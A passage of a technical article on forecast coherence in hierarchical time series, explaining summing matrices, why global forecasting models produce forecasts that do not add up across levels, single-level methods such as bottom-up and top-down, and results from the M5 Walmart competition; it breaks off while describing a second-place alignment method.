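# Coherence of forecasts across hierarchical levels in global forecasting models

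## Hierarchies of time series and models trained on many series

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the number of cartons of milk a store sells each day. Many time series are sums of others. For example, a store's sales are the sum of its items' sales, and a state's sales are the sum of its stores' sales. A set of series in which some are fixed sums of others is a hierarchy, and hierarchical forecasting means predicting every series in it. Past values in a hierarchy add up because every level counts the same cartons, but the forecast for a state usually differs from the sum of the forecasts for its stores, even when a single model produces all of them.

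### The summing matrix

Take a shop that sells two items. Let A and B be the units of each item sold on a given day and T the shop's total, so that T = A + B. There are three series here, but anyone who knows A and B also knows T. The usual notation puts all the series into a vector y, the most detailed ones (the bottom series) into a shorter vector b, and the addition into a matrix S, the summing matrix, so that y = S b:

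```
[ T ]   [ 1  1 ]
[ A ] = [ 1  0 ] [ A ]
[ B ]   [ 0  1 ] [ B ]
```

Each row of S belongs to one series and each column to one bottom series. A 1 means that the column's bottom series counts towards the row's series. The top row adds A and B to give T, and the lower rows copy A and B. Series such as T, which are sums of others, are called aggregate series.

Now let the owner open a second shop. T becomes the total of both shops, A and B become the sales of each item across both, and there are four bottom series: A1 (item A in shop 1), A2, B1 and B2. The seven series form a tree, with T at the top, A and B below it, and the four bottom series below those. The matrix now has seven rows and four columns:

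```
       A1 A2 B1 B2
T    [  1  1  1  1 ]
A    [  1  1  0  0 ]
B    [  0  0  1  1 ]
A1   [  1  0  0  0 ]
A2   [  0  1  0  0 ]
B1   [  0  0  1  0 ]
B2   [  0  0  0  1 ]
```

In this tree every series except T has exactly one parent. The owner will probably also want a total for each shop, A1 + B1 and A2 + B2. A single tree cannot also include these totals, because A1 would then have two parents, item A and shop 1. A hierarchy that sums over crossed dimensions, such as item and shop, is called grouped. To represent it, S needs only two more rows, (1 0 1 0) and (0 1 0 1), which bring the number of series to nine.

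Sums can also run over time. Seven daily sales figures add up to a weekly one, which gives an S with eight rows and seven columns. *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (Girolimetto, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a quarterly series with four quarters, two half-years and one year, whose summing matrix is the seven-row matrix above. The paper also combines sums over time with sums across series. If the one-shop example used quarterly data, each of its three series would have seven values per year, and the eight quarterly figures for A and B would determine all 21 values.

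### Coherent forecasts

A base forecast is a model's forecast for a series before any adjustment. A set of forecasts is coherent if it satisfies the same sums as the data, that is, if it equals S times some vector of bottom forecasts. Geometrically, the triples (T, A, B) with T = A + B form a plane in three-dimensional space that always contains the data but usually not the base forecasts.

Suppose the base forecasts for tomorrow are 100 for T, 60 for A and 50 for B. The coherence error is the gap between the direct forecast of an aggregate and the sum of the forecasts of its parts. Here the parts sum to 110, so the error is 10 units, or 10% of the direct forecast. We cannot tell from this error alone which forecasts are inaccurate, because tomorrow's total may be 100, 110 or some other value, such as 85.

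Coherence matters to planners because they act on different levels of the same hierarchy. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2026), in *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down*, list decisions about replenishment for each item in each store, capacity and assortment for the store, and strategy at category or national level. If the stockroom orders for 110 units while head office budgets for 100, at least one plan is based on a wrong figure. Two old methods avoid the conflict by forecasting a single level. The bottom-up method forecasts the bottom series and sums the forecasts, while the top-down method forecasts the total and splits it by proportions.

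### Local and global models

A company with tens of thousands of time series can fit a separate model to each series, which is the local approach, or fit one model with one set of parameters to all of them, which is the global approach. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) is the standard theoretical treatment of this choice.

The simplest case is an autoregression, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last M values. The local version estimates M weights for each series from that series alone. The global version estimates a single set of M weights from all the series together. To fit it, the forecaster cuts every series into rows, each holding M consecutive values and the value that followed, and stacks the rows into one table. Montero-Manso and Hyndman tried this on 617 monthly series from an early forecasting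 competition. One global autoregression with 25 weights gave more accurate forecasts than the standard local methods, including an automatic procedure that needed about 1,600 parameters for the same set.

Pooling helps because single series are short. A model with even a few parameters can fit the noise in a few dozen observations, and the pooled table has far more rows to learn from. Montero-Manso and Hyndman make the argument precise with a bound. Suppose there are K independent series, each worth N independent observations, and errors lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on new data exceeds the error on the training data by less than

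√( (log C + log(2/δ)) / (2NK) )

where C is the number of different functions, or combinations of functions, that the method could have chosen. For a global method C stays the same however many series there are, so the bound tightens as K grows. A local method that picks one of H functions for each series has C = H^K, hence log C = K log H. The K then cancels in the main term, which stays at log H / (2N) under the root, and extra series bring almost nothing. By the same arithmetic a global model can afford to be much more complex than any one of the local models it replaces, which is part of the case for using neural networks here.

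A single function that serves every series can in principle be as flexible as a separate model for each. Montero-Manso and Hyndman show that for any set of local forecasts, some global function can reproduce them, because the function takes a series' history as its input and so can treat different histories differently. In practice, it may need a longer stretch of history than the local models do.

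The bound assumes independent series, but the series in a hierarchy are dependent by construction, since T is exactly A + B. Montero-Manso and Hyndman concede that global models lose their guarantee under heavy dependence, so the case for using them on hierarchies has to rest on experiments. In *Local vs. Global Models for Hierarchical Forecasting*, Zhao and Abolghasemi (2024) ran one on the sales of 3,049 Walmart products. Each product formed a small hierarchy of 14 series: a total, three states and ten stores. They trained the same kind of decision-tree model in three ways: one model per series (42,686 models), one per product (3,049 models) and a single model for all the series. The error for the product totals fell from 1.33 with local models to 1.16 with one model per product and 0.77 with the single model. At store level, the corresponding errors were 0.87, 0.82 and 0.91. The single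 model was thus much the best at the top of the hierarchy but slightly the worst at the bottom, so judging such models by one average can mislead.

Global models share parameters across series but not necessarily inputs. In Montero-Manso and Hyndman's sense, they "only require observations of a single time series for forecasting". Such a model is trained on A, B and T together, but its forecast of T may use only T's own past, and likewise for A and B. A model that takes several series as input at once is multivariate, which is a separate property, and a model can be both global and multivariate.

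### The two usual datasets

Zhao and Abolghasemi's sales figures come from the M5 competition of 2020, in which 5,507 teams forecast unit sales at Walmart. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the data, which cover daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016. Teams had to forecast the last 28 days. The products fall into three categories and seven departments. These product groups cross with stores and states, so the hierarchy is a grouped one, with 12 levels.

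| Level | One series for each | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole company | 1 |
| 2 | state | 3 |
| 3 | store | 10 |
| 4 | category | 3 |
| 5 | department | 7 |
| 6 | state and category | 9 |
| 7 | state and department | 21 |
| 8 | store and category | 30 |
| 9 | store and department | 70 |
| 10 | product | 3,049 |
| 11 | product and state | 9,147 |
| 12 | product and store | 30,490 |
| | all levels | 42,840 |

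Only 154 of the 42,840 series are above the level of single products. Many of the bottom series are intermittent, with long runs of zeros and an occasional sale. The organisers accepted forecasts only for the 30,490 bottom series and added them up to get the rest, so every entry was coherent regardless of the forecasting method.

The other common benchmark is Australian domestic tourism, which comes in two versions. *SLOTH* (2023) describes the smaller one as quarterly data from 1998 to 2006, with 89 series in 4 levels, 56 at the bottom and 33 aggregates. The larger one is monthly, runs from 1998 to 2016 and counts the nights that Australians spent away from home. It covers one country, 7 states, 27 zones and 76 regions, or 111 places in all. Each place has one series for all travel and one for each of four purposes (holiday, visiting friends and relatives, business, other), which gives 555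 series in 8 levels. The bottom level has 304 series, one for each purpose in each of the 76 regions.

Papers sometimes count the larger set differently. *Constructing hierarchical time series through clustering* (2024) gives 525 unique series, because some zones contain a single region and their series appear twice among the 555. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Operator-Valued Kernels* (2026) uses 415, because it omits the split by purpose above the regional level. Average scores from papers with different counts are not strictly comparable.

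The tourism data also show how large coherence errors can be in practice. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) tests a pretrained forecasting model, which is a global model trained on a large mixed collection of series and then applied to new series without retraining. When Chronos-2 forecast each series separately, the mean coherence error was 3.8% on the 89-series version of the data and 15.2% on the 555-series version. The two versions also differ in frequency, so size alone may not explain the larger error.

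### Measures of error

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is a forecast's average absolute error divided by the average absolute error of a naive forecast on the training data. The naive forecast usually repeats the previous value. Zhao and Abolghasemi report their figures in MASE, which makes errors comparable across series of different sizes.

The M5 competition measured accuracy with the weighted root mean squared scaled error (WRMSSE), which takes the root of the scaled squared error for each series and averages the results over all 42,840 series, with weights proportional to recent dollar sales. Makridakis and colleagues chose squared over absolute errors because absolute errors favor forecasts of the median, which is zero for an item that sells on fewer than half of all days. Since dollar sales sum to the same amount at each of the 12 levels, every level carries equal weight, and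 the single company total counts as much as all 30,490 bottom series together. Small errors in the same direction across the bottom series can therefore worsen the score substantially, because they add up at the higher levels.

Forecasts often take the form of quantiles or whole probability distributions. Pinball loss measures the error of a single quantile forecast. For the quantile at level q, the loss is q times the distance between the forecast and the outcome if the outcome is above the forecast, and 1 − q times that distance if it is below. If the forecast for the 90% quantile is 100, the loss is 9 for an outcome of 110 and 1 for an outcome of 90.

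The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores the whole forecast distribution. *CLOVER* (Négiar, Olivares and colleagues, 2023) defines it as E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|, where y is the outcome and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. It equals twice the pinball loss integrated over quantile levels q from 0 to 1, and it reduces to the absolute error when the forecast puts all its probability on one number.

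All four measures score one series at a time. Forecasts can do well on any of them without adding up across the hierarchy, so a comparison of methods has to report coherence error separately.

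## Why forecasts from one model do not add up

Forecasts from a single global model do not add up across hierarchical levels, even though all series share one method, one loss function and one set of parameters. Incoherence is usually explained by different people or programs having made the forecasts. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) points out that even a centralised process may model series separately, with different data, methods or objectives. A global model removes most of these differences, but at least six causes of incoherence remain, and some would persist even with unlimited training data.

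### Different information for each series

Under squared error the best forecast is the conditional mean, the average of all the values that could follow given what the forecaster knows. Means add. If Ω stands for any body of information, then

E[T | Ω] = E[A | Ω] + E[B | Ω]

because T = A + B in every possible future. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, start from this identity and stress that Ω has to be the same in all three places. The usual global model breaks that condition because, as *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) notes, it still forecasts each series on its own. The forecast of T then estimates E[T | past of T] and the forecast of A estimates E[A | past of A], and these quantities need not add.

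Nguyen and colleagues give an example with no estimation error. A hidden factor f follows f_t = 0.6 f_(t−1) plus noise. Each of two bottom series equals 1 + 0.8 f_t plus its own noise, and the total is their sum. All the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The ideal forecast of each series from its own past is a constant plus a weighted sum of past values, where the value k periods back has weight (0.6 − θ)θ^(k−1). Since θ is 0.24 for the total and 0.33 for each part, the latest observation has a weight of 0.36 in the forecast of the total and 0.27 in the forecasts of the parts. The weights differ because the separate noises partly cancel in the sum, which makes the total's latest value a better guide to the hidden factor.

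Suppose both bottom series rise by one unit after a long time at their averages. Their forecasts go up by 0.27 each, or 0.54 together. The total has risen by two units, so its forecast goes up by 0.72. All three forecasts are the best possible from their inputs, and a larger model with more data would only reproduce the gap more exactly. Comparing accuracy may not reveal the gap either. Silvestrini argues in *What do we know about comparing aggregate and disaggregate forecasts?* that a direct forecast and a sum of component forecasts can have equal mean squared errors without being the same forecast.

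Nguyen and colleagues prove that if T, A and B are each regressed on the same predictors by least squares, the three forecasts add up exactly. The coefficients for each series are a fixed matrix, (X′X)⁻¹X′, times the past values of that series, so a series that is the sum of two others gets the sum of their coefficients. Useless predictors give poor forecasts, but the forecasts still add up. The result also holds for ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, if the amount of shrinkage is the same for every series.

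### Functions that do not add

Leave the question of information aside and consider the shared function itself. Let x_A and x_B be the recent histories of the two items, each a list of M values, so that the history of the total is x_A + x_B. A global model f that takes one history at a time is coherent for all possible histories only if

f(x_A + x_B) = f(x_A) + f(x_B)

The condition f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only continuous solutions are linear autoregressions without an intercept. Setting both histories to zero gives f(0) = 2f(0), so f(0) = 0. Setting them equal gives f(2x) = 2f(x), and the same argument gives f(rx) = r f(x) for any fraction r, which continuity extends to all numbers. Any history is the sum of M histories with at most one non-zero entry each, so f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_M x_M.

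Giving the total its own function helps very little. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) treats the same equation in a biological setting and proves that, even when the aggregate has a separate function, the function for the parts must be linear apart from a constant.

A global model uses the same function at every level, so even a constant term can keep its forecasts from adding up. In a linear autoregression with intercept c, the forecasts for an aggregate's m children include a total of mc from the intercept, while the direct forecast for the aggregate includes only c, which leaves a gap of (m − 1)c. With an intercept of 0.1 units a day, the forecasts for the 3,049 products in one Walmart store would sum to about 305 units a day more than the direct forecast for the store.

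Neural networks and decision trees are nonlinear, and their users want this because a linear model applies the same weights to every history.

Many neural forecasters divide each series by its own level before passing it to the network, then multiply the output by that level. As a result, if every past value doubles, so does the forecast. Additivity is a stronger property. The rule "predict the larger of the last two values" scales in this way but is not additive. If item A sold 10 and then 4, and item B sold 2 and then 8, the rule forecasts 10 and 8, which sum to 18. Total sales were 12 on both days, so the forecast for the total is 12. If B had instead sold 5 and then 2, in proportion to A, the rule would have forecast 10 for A, 5 for B and 15 for the total, and the forecasts would have added up. Models that scale in this way are therefore coherent when the series are proportional to each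 other, but not necessarily otherwise.

The pretrained model Chronos-2 shows the same effect in its preprocessing. It subtracts each series' historical mean, divides by its standard deviation, and reverses both steps after forecasting. Historical means add across a hierarchy, but standard deviations do not. For the histories (10, 4) and (2, 8) and their total (12, 12), the means are 7, 5 and 12, while the standard deviations are 3, 3 and 0. Because reversing the scaling multiplies by the standard deviation, the same non-zero network output for all three series would still give forecasts that do not add up.

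### Identifiers and covariates

Besides a series' history, global models often take as input an identifier for the series or a level embedding, which is a learned vector for each level of the hierarchy, such as item, store or state. Either input lets a single network apply a different function to each series or level.

Giving each series its own intercept can help in a linear model. If the weights are shared, the forecasts add when the intercept for the total T equals the sum of the intercepts for its parts A and B. Least squares guarantees this when all series cover the same dates, because each intercept is an average of past targets minus a weighted average of past inputs, and both kinds of average add. A neural network does not guarantee that forecasts add, because it passes the series embedding and the history together through non-linear layers, and ordinary training does not force the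 output for T to equal the sum of the outputs for A and B.

Covariates are inputs other than past values, such as prices, promotions and holidays. A holiday flag equals 1 for every series on the same day. If a shared linear model adds 5 units for a holiday, it adds 5 to the forecast for each of the m children and 5 to the direct forecast for their total. The sum of the children's forecasts then exceeds the direct forecast by 5(m − 1). The flag works like an intercept that applies only on holidays.

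The way promotions are coded affects whether forecasts add up. Suppose that item A is on promotion, item B is not, and the model adds 20 units for a promotion. If the total's promotion variable is the share of items on promotion, 0.5, the forecast for the total rises by 10 units while the item forecasts rise by 20. Using the number of promoted items instead would keep the forecasts coherent. The same fix does not work for prices, because the sum of two items' prices is not a meaningful price for the total.

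A linear model can therefore be coherent in two ways. It can apply shared weights to inputs that add up across the hierarchy, or separate weights to inputs that are identical for every series. A typical global model fits neither case exactly, because it applies shared parameters to a mix of inputs. Histories add up across the hierarchy, holiday flags are identical for every series, and prices have neither property.

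### The loss function

The loss used in training determines which statistic of the future distribution a forecast estimates. Squared error leads to the mean, absolute error to the median, and pinball loss to a quantile. Of these, only the mean is additive in general, so the medians or quantiles of individual series need not sum to the median or quantile of their total.

If two independent items each sell one unit with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, the median for each is 0. The chance that neither sells is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the total is at least 1 with probability 0.64, and its median is 1. A model that minimizes expected absolute error forecasts the median, so even if it had learned these probabilities perfectly, it would forecast 0 for each item and 1 for the total. Retail data contain many such items, so a well-trained model can forecast zero for every slow-moving product in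 a store and a large positive number for their total.

In *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, Kolassa (2023) considers two series with the same continuous, right-skewed distribution (gamma with mean 2). He computes the best forecast of each series and of their total under three error measures.

| Error measure | Sum of the two best forecasts | Best forecast of the total: independent series | Correlation 0.78 | Correlation −0.66 |
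|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| Absolute percentage error | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

The gap changes with the correlation between the two bottom series even though their individual distributions stay the same, so no correction based only on those distributions could close it. Kolassa concludes that demanding coherence from forecasts tuned for percentage error makes no more sense than demanding it from quantiles. He recommends squared error for judging coherent point forecasts, and would allow absolute error where the predictive distributions are symmetric, because the mean and median then coincide. Predictive distributions for daily sales of single products are rarely symmetric.

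Hu and Kang (2026) note in *Coherence is not enough* that the mean, which is additive, is the best forecast under every loss in the Bregman family. The family includes squared error and the Poisson deviance, a common choice for count data. Kolassa therefore goes slightly too far in naming squared error and its relatives as the only measures whose optimal forecasts add. A forecaster who dislikes squared error for sales counts has alternatives that still target the mean.

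Quantiles are even less likely to add up. The 95% quantile of a total is usually smaller than the sum of the parts' 95% quantiles, because the parts rarely all reach unusually high values at once. It can also be larger. In an example from Hu and Kang, two independent items each sell one unit with probability 0.04 and otherwise sell none. Each item's 95% quantile is 0, but the total is 0 only 92% of the time, so its 95% quantile is 1. Hu and Kang also prove, for continuous distributions under mild conditions, that quantiles add up at every probability level only when all the series rise and fall together as increasing functions of a single random number. Quantiles can therefore fail to add up even when they come from a joint distribution in which the parts always sum to the total.

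*Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series* (2021) notes that quantiles do not generally add up, and its method makes the median forecast coherent and adjusts the other quantiles from there. For skewed series, this still forces the median forecasts to add up when the true medians do not. Ansari and colleagues train Chronos-2 on pinball loss at 21 quantile levels, and it outputs no mean, so even perfect training would not make its forecasts add up.

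### Transforms, clipping and random draws

Forecasters often train on the logarithm of sales to stop large values from dominating. The model then averages logarithms, and converting back gives a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean. Suppose two independent items each sell 1 or 9 units with equal probability. The geometric mean for each is 3, so the forecasts sum to 6. The total is 2, 10 or 18 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and its geometric mean is about 7.7. The ordinary means do add up, at 5 for each item and 10 for the total. This problem is specific to losses that target a mean. Taking logarithms and converting back leaves a quantile unchanged, so the log-like transform in Chronos-2 does not alter which quantiles that model estimates.

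Clipping negative forecasts to zero can make coherent forecasts incoherent. If a model forecasts 5 for A, −2 for B and 3 for their total, T, the forecasts add up. But sales cannot be negative, so the software replaces −2 with 0, and the parts now sum to 5 while the total is still 3. Rounding to whole units has a similar but smaller effect.

Some models produce a forecast by simulating many futures and averaging them. If the software simulates each series separately, the averages contain independent random errors. Suppose the simulated values of A, B and T have standard deviations of 12, 16 and 20 units. With 100 draws per series, the coherence error due to chance has a standard deviation of √(12² + 16² + 20²)/√100, or about 2.8 units. With 10,000 draws, it falls to about 0.28 units.

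### Differences of scale and smoothness

Aggregate series are larger, smoother and far fewer than the series beneath them, so a model fitted to all the series together mostly learns how the bottom-level ones behave.

In the example from Nguyen and colleagues, a shared linear rule fitted mainly to the bottom series would put a weight of about 0.27 on the latest value at every level. Its forecasts would add up apart from the intercept, but they would react too little to changes in the total. A more flexible model could detect the total's smoother history and use a weight of 0.36 there, which would make its forecasts more accurate but less coherent.

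Differences in scale can have a much larger effect. In *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on the individual series of a hierarchy, using past values in their original units as inputs. They then used the same model to forecast the grand total directly. They tested this on five sets of monthly data: a field-service marketplace run by their employer, a simulated hierarchy, M5, Australian tourism and a British online retailer. The forecast was more than 90% too low on all five, and on M5 it was too low by a factor of 496. Three tree libraries gave the same kind of result.

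A decision tree sorts each input into a leaf and returns the average training target in that leaf, so a single tree cannot predict more than the largest value it was trained on. If the total is g times that value, the percentage error is at least 1 − 1/g. Boosted trees have no such exact limit, but in 48 test fits none of the forecasts exceeded the largest training target. The national tourism total is about 8 times the largest bottom series, so the formula gives a minimum error of 87.5%, and the measured error was about 96%. In simulations, the error was already 34% when the total was 1.15 times the largest training value, and 59% when it was twice that value.

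Two changes to the target prevented the collapse. One was to divide each series by its own mean, as Montero-Manso and Hyndman had recommended, and the other was to predict the change from the same month a year earlier. Log transforms, the Tweedie loss popular in M5, series identifiers, deeper trees and longer histories did not prevent it.

| Data | Error for the total, original units | With each series scaled | With yearly changes |
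|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | 97.8% | 5.4% | 11.0% |
| Simulated | 93.2% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| M5, monthly | 99.8% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Australian tourism | 96.1% | 9.6% | 4.6% |

These errors compare one-month-ahead forecasts with the actual total, so they do not measure coherence directly. But a direct forecast that is one five-hundredth of the true total will be far below the sum of any reasonable forecasts for the parts.

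The result seems to contradict Zhao and Abolghasemi, whose single tree model did best at the top of each product's hierarchy. But their training data included the product totals, and the series in each hierarchy differed in scale by only about one order of magnitude. Islam and Mohammed tested this explanation by adding all levels to the training data. On the tourism data, the error for the total fell from 96% to 14%. On M5 it fell only to 69%, because one grand total among 30,490 bottom series has almost no influence on the fit. Giving that total more weight reduced the error to 35% at best. Training on every level is therefore not enough in a large hierarchy unless the series are also on a common scale.

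Neural networks do not have leaves, so the ceiling does not directly apply to them, but the one network that Islam and Mohammed tried was also sensitive to scale. That network, DeepAR, is a global recurrent network that divides each series by its mean as a built-in step. On the simulated hierarchy, its error for the total was between 4% and 9% with this step on. With the step off, it forecast close to zero and the error was 100% in all three runs. This result comes from one architecture on one artificial dataset, so it is weak evidence of how other networks would fail. Since per-series scaling is standard in neural forecasters, a collapse of this size is unlikely in practice, and smaller disagreements like those described earlier are more likely.

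### What more data or training could remove

If a network could represent any function, were trained without limit on squared error, and received the past of the whole hierarchy as input for every series, its forecasts would approach the conditional means given that common information, and those means add up. The function would not need to be additive in the sense of Cauchy's equation, because its input for T would no longer be just the sum of its inputs for A and B. Gaps due to non-linearity, embeddings and unevenly coded covariates would shrink as the fit improved, though they would not reach zero with finite data. Random error from simulation shrinks with the number of draws. Scaling can also fix the collapse at the aggregate, but longer histories do not, because Islam and Mohammed found the collapse at every training length from 36 to 120 months.

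Even a perfectly trained model would produce forecasts that do not add up if it used only each series' own past, predicted medians or other quantiles, or distorted its forecasts through a log transform or clipping. Removing these causes requires a different input, a different loss or a correction after the forecast. Changing the input alone removes only part of the error. When Ansari and colleagues gave Chronos-2 all the series of a hierarchy together, its mean coherence error fell by about half on the smaller tourism dataset, to 2.0%, and by about 70% on the larger one, to 4.4%. Because Chronos-2 estimates quantiles, some of the remaining error would persist even with perfect training.

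## Forecasting one level and deriving the others

The most direct way to make forecasts consistent across levels is to forecast one level and compute all the others from it. The results then add up exactly, whatever model produced them. They may be less accurate, however, because they don't use information from the other levels.

### Bottom-up, top-down and middle-out

One formula covers all the methods of this kind. Let ŷ be the vector of base forecasts for every series. A matrix G turns them into forecasts for the bottom series, and the summing matrix S adds those up:

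ỹ = S G ŷ

G has one row for each bottom-level series and one column for each series in the hierarchy. Multiplying by S is the last step, so ỹ is coherent for any G.

Take again the shop with base forecasts of 100 for the total T, 60 for item A and 50 for item B. The bottom-up method keeps the item forecasts and ignores the forecast for the total:

```
        T  A  B
A    [  0  1  0 ]
B    [  0  0  1 ]
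```

The coherent forecasts are 110, 60 and 50. The column of zeros means that nobody needs to forecast T in the first place.

The top-down method keeps only the forecast for T and splits it by proportions p_A and p_B, which sum to 1:

```
        T   A  B
A    [ p_A  0  0 ]
B    [ p_B  0  0 ]
```

OTexts' *Single level approaches*, part of an online forecasting textbook, gives two ways to use past data to split a total forecast among items. Suppose a shop sold 30 units of item A and 10 of item B on one day, and 30 of each on the next. The first method averages A's daily shares of sales, 0.75 and 0.5, to get 0.625. The second, which gives busy days more weight, divides A's average sales by the shop's average sales, 30/50, to get 0.6. If the forecast for the whole shop is 100 units, the forecast for A is 62.5 with the first method and 60 with the second.

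Historical proportions are out of date as soon as an item's share starts to change, so a third option is to take the proportions from the base forecasts. The base forecasts are 60 for A and 50 for B, so A receives 60/110 of the 100 units, or 54.5, and B receives 45.5. In a deeper tree, the forecaster repeats the split at each branch. If the base forecasts for item A are 40 in shop 1 and 30 in shop 2, shop 1 receives 40/70 of the 54.5 units, or 31.2. Because the proportions depend on the base forecasts, G changes with every new set of forecasts. OTexts reports that forecast proportions tend to work better than historical ones. Later methods learn the proportions with a neural network, or draw them at random to produce whole distributions.

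Middle-out starts from a level in between, sums upward and splits downward. In the tree with two items and two shops, starting from the items gives

```
        T    A      B    A1 A2 B1 B2
A1   [  0   q_A     0     0  0  0  0 ]
A2   [  0  1-q_A    0     0  0  0  0 ]
B1   [  0    0     q_B    0  0  0  0 ]
B2   [  0    0    1-q_B   0  0  0  0 ]
```

where q_A and q_B are shop 1's shares of the sales of each item. OTexts restricts middle-out to strict trees, since a bottom series in a grouped hierarchy has several parents. It can still work in a grouped hierarchy if each bottom series belongs to exactly one series at the chosen level.

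### Detail and bias on the way down

A forecast for the total does not show which items will sell. Splitting it by fixed proportions misses changes in each item's share of sales, such as when item A goes on promotion, or when A sells mainly in summer and B mainly in winter. However, the total is easier to forecast than its parts, and according to OTexts, top-down forecasting is useful for series with low counts, where an item's own history is mostly noise.

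Top-down forecasts can also be biased, meaning wrong on average, even when the base forecasts are unbiased. Let μ be the vector of expected sales of the bottom series. Unbiased base forecasts average S μ, so the resulting forecasts for the bottom series average G S μ. This equals μ for every possible μ only if G S is the identity matrix, as it is for bottom-up. For top-down, G S μ is the expected total multiplied by the proportions, which equals μ only if the proportions match the true expected shares. If expected sales are 70 for A and 30 for B but the historical proportions are 0.6 and 0.4, the forecast for A averages 60 even if the forecast for the total is unbiased.

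Forecast proportions do not remove the bias, because a ratio of unbiased forecasts is not unbiased. Suppose the base forecasts are unbiased, with the forecast always 100 for T and 40 for B, but 40 or 80 with equal probability for A. Item A's share is then 1/2 or 2/3, and its final forecast is 50 or 66.7. The average is 58.3 instead of 60.

This bias comes from multiplying by shares. *Understanding forecast reconciliation* explains how base forecasts made at any level can yield unbiased forecasts for the whole hierarchy. In the shop example, we could keep T at 100 and subtract 5 units from each item forecast, giving 55 and 45. If the base forecasts are unbiased, the gap between the total forecast and the sum of the item forecasts is zero on average, so subtracting a fixed share of it from each item introduces no bias. But this correction uses forecasts from both levels, so it is not a single-level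 method.

### Errors on the way up

Bottom-up keeps all the detail and adds no bias of its own, but it sums the errors along with the forecasts. Suppose there are m items, each with forecast errors of variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the m variances plus the covariances of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each equal to r v. The error of the total therefore has variance

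m v + m(m − 1) r v = m v (1 + (m − 1) r)

Suppose each of the 3,049 products in a Walmart store sells one unit a day on average, with an error variance v of 1. If the errors are independent, the error in the store total has a standard deviation of √3,049, or about 55 units, which is 1.8% of sales. If the errors instead have a correlation r of only 0.01, the variance of the total error is 31.5 times as large, and the standard deviation rises to about 310 units, or 10% of sales. Adding products would barely reduce this percentage, because it approaches √(r v), here 10%, as the number of products m grows.

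A shared bias, such as the one from a shared intercept, does not cancel at all.

The usual training loss for item forecasts does little to discourage such errors. It averages squared errors item by item, so it depends on v but not on r. In the example, removing the shared part of the error would lower the typical item error by 0.5% and the typical error of the store total by about 82%. Two models can therefore have almost the same item-level error even when one model's error at the top level is several times the other's.

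### Global models in the M5 competition

In the M5 competition of 2020, bottom-up forecasting with global models dominated. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat the best benchmark, which fitted exponential smoothing (a weighted average of past values in which older values count less) to each bottom series and summed the results. Most of the leading teams whose methods are known used LightGBM, a software library for gradient-boosted trees. Islam and Mohammed note that bottom-up forecasting avoids the collapse they measured, because the trees don't have to predict a total far outside their training range.

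Makridakis and colleagues report that the winner, YeonJun Im, trained one model for each store, one for each category in each store and one for each department in each store, 110 in all. He did this twice, once with recursive models, which treat their own earlier forecasts as past sales, and once with direct models, which do not. Each item forecast was the average of the forecasts from six of the 220 models. The training loss assumed a Tweedie distribution, which allows for many zeros and a long right tail. Im's error was 22.4% below the benchmark's.

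Among the top 50 teams, the average improvement over the benchmark was 40% for the company total but only 3% at the three product levels. Im ranked between 11th and 13th of these 50 at the product levels and won because of his results at the middle and upper levels.

Ma and Fildes tested whether such results would hold in other weeks. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, reran several methods on five consecutive four-week periods, ending with the official test period. They trained one recursive and one direct LightGBM model on all 30,490 bottom series, using Im's input variables, and also reran his ensemble. For comparison they built a global middle-out model, which forecast the 70 store-department series and split each by its products' shares of sales over the previous four weeks. These were the scaled errors for the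 company total:

| Period | Bottom-up, recursive | Bottom-up, direct | Im's ensemble | Middle-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.561 | 0.455 | 0.298 |
| 2 | 0.558 | 0.550 | 0.470 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.238 | 0.232 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.213 | 0.565 | 0.540 | 0.368 |
| 5 (official) | 0.537 | 0.188 | 0.201 | 0.277 |

Over the same periods, the errors of the two single bottom-up models at the lowest level stayed between 0.81 and 0.87. Ma and Fildes attribute the swings at the top to changes in the correlation between item errors. In period 4 the recursive model had the lowest correlations of the three single models they compared, and in period 5 it had the highest at most upper levels. Averaged over all 12 levels, middle-out beat Im's ensemble in every period except the official one. The single direct model would have scored 0.510 in the official period, better than Im's winning 0.520.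 Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery", which seems fair for the order of the leading teams. Global models kept their advantage for the items themselves in all five periods.

In their tests, models trained on more products together were usually more accurate at the bottom level. This pattern did not hold for the company total. In the official period, using a separate recursive model for each department in each store gave less than half the error in the total of using one for each store (0.247 against 0.540). Separate models may make less similar mistakes, which would lower r.

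### Aligning item forecasts with a forecast of the total

The second-placed team tried to correct the shared error directly. Anderer and Li (2021) describe the method, which Anderer developed during the competition, in *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts*. He forecast the company total with N-BEATS, a deep neural network that uses only a series' own past. He forecast the items with one LightGBM model per store, trained on prices, calendar variables and product identifiers but not on past sales.

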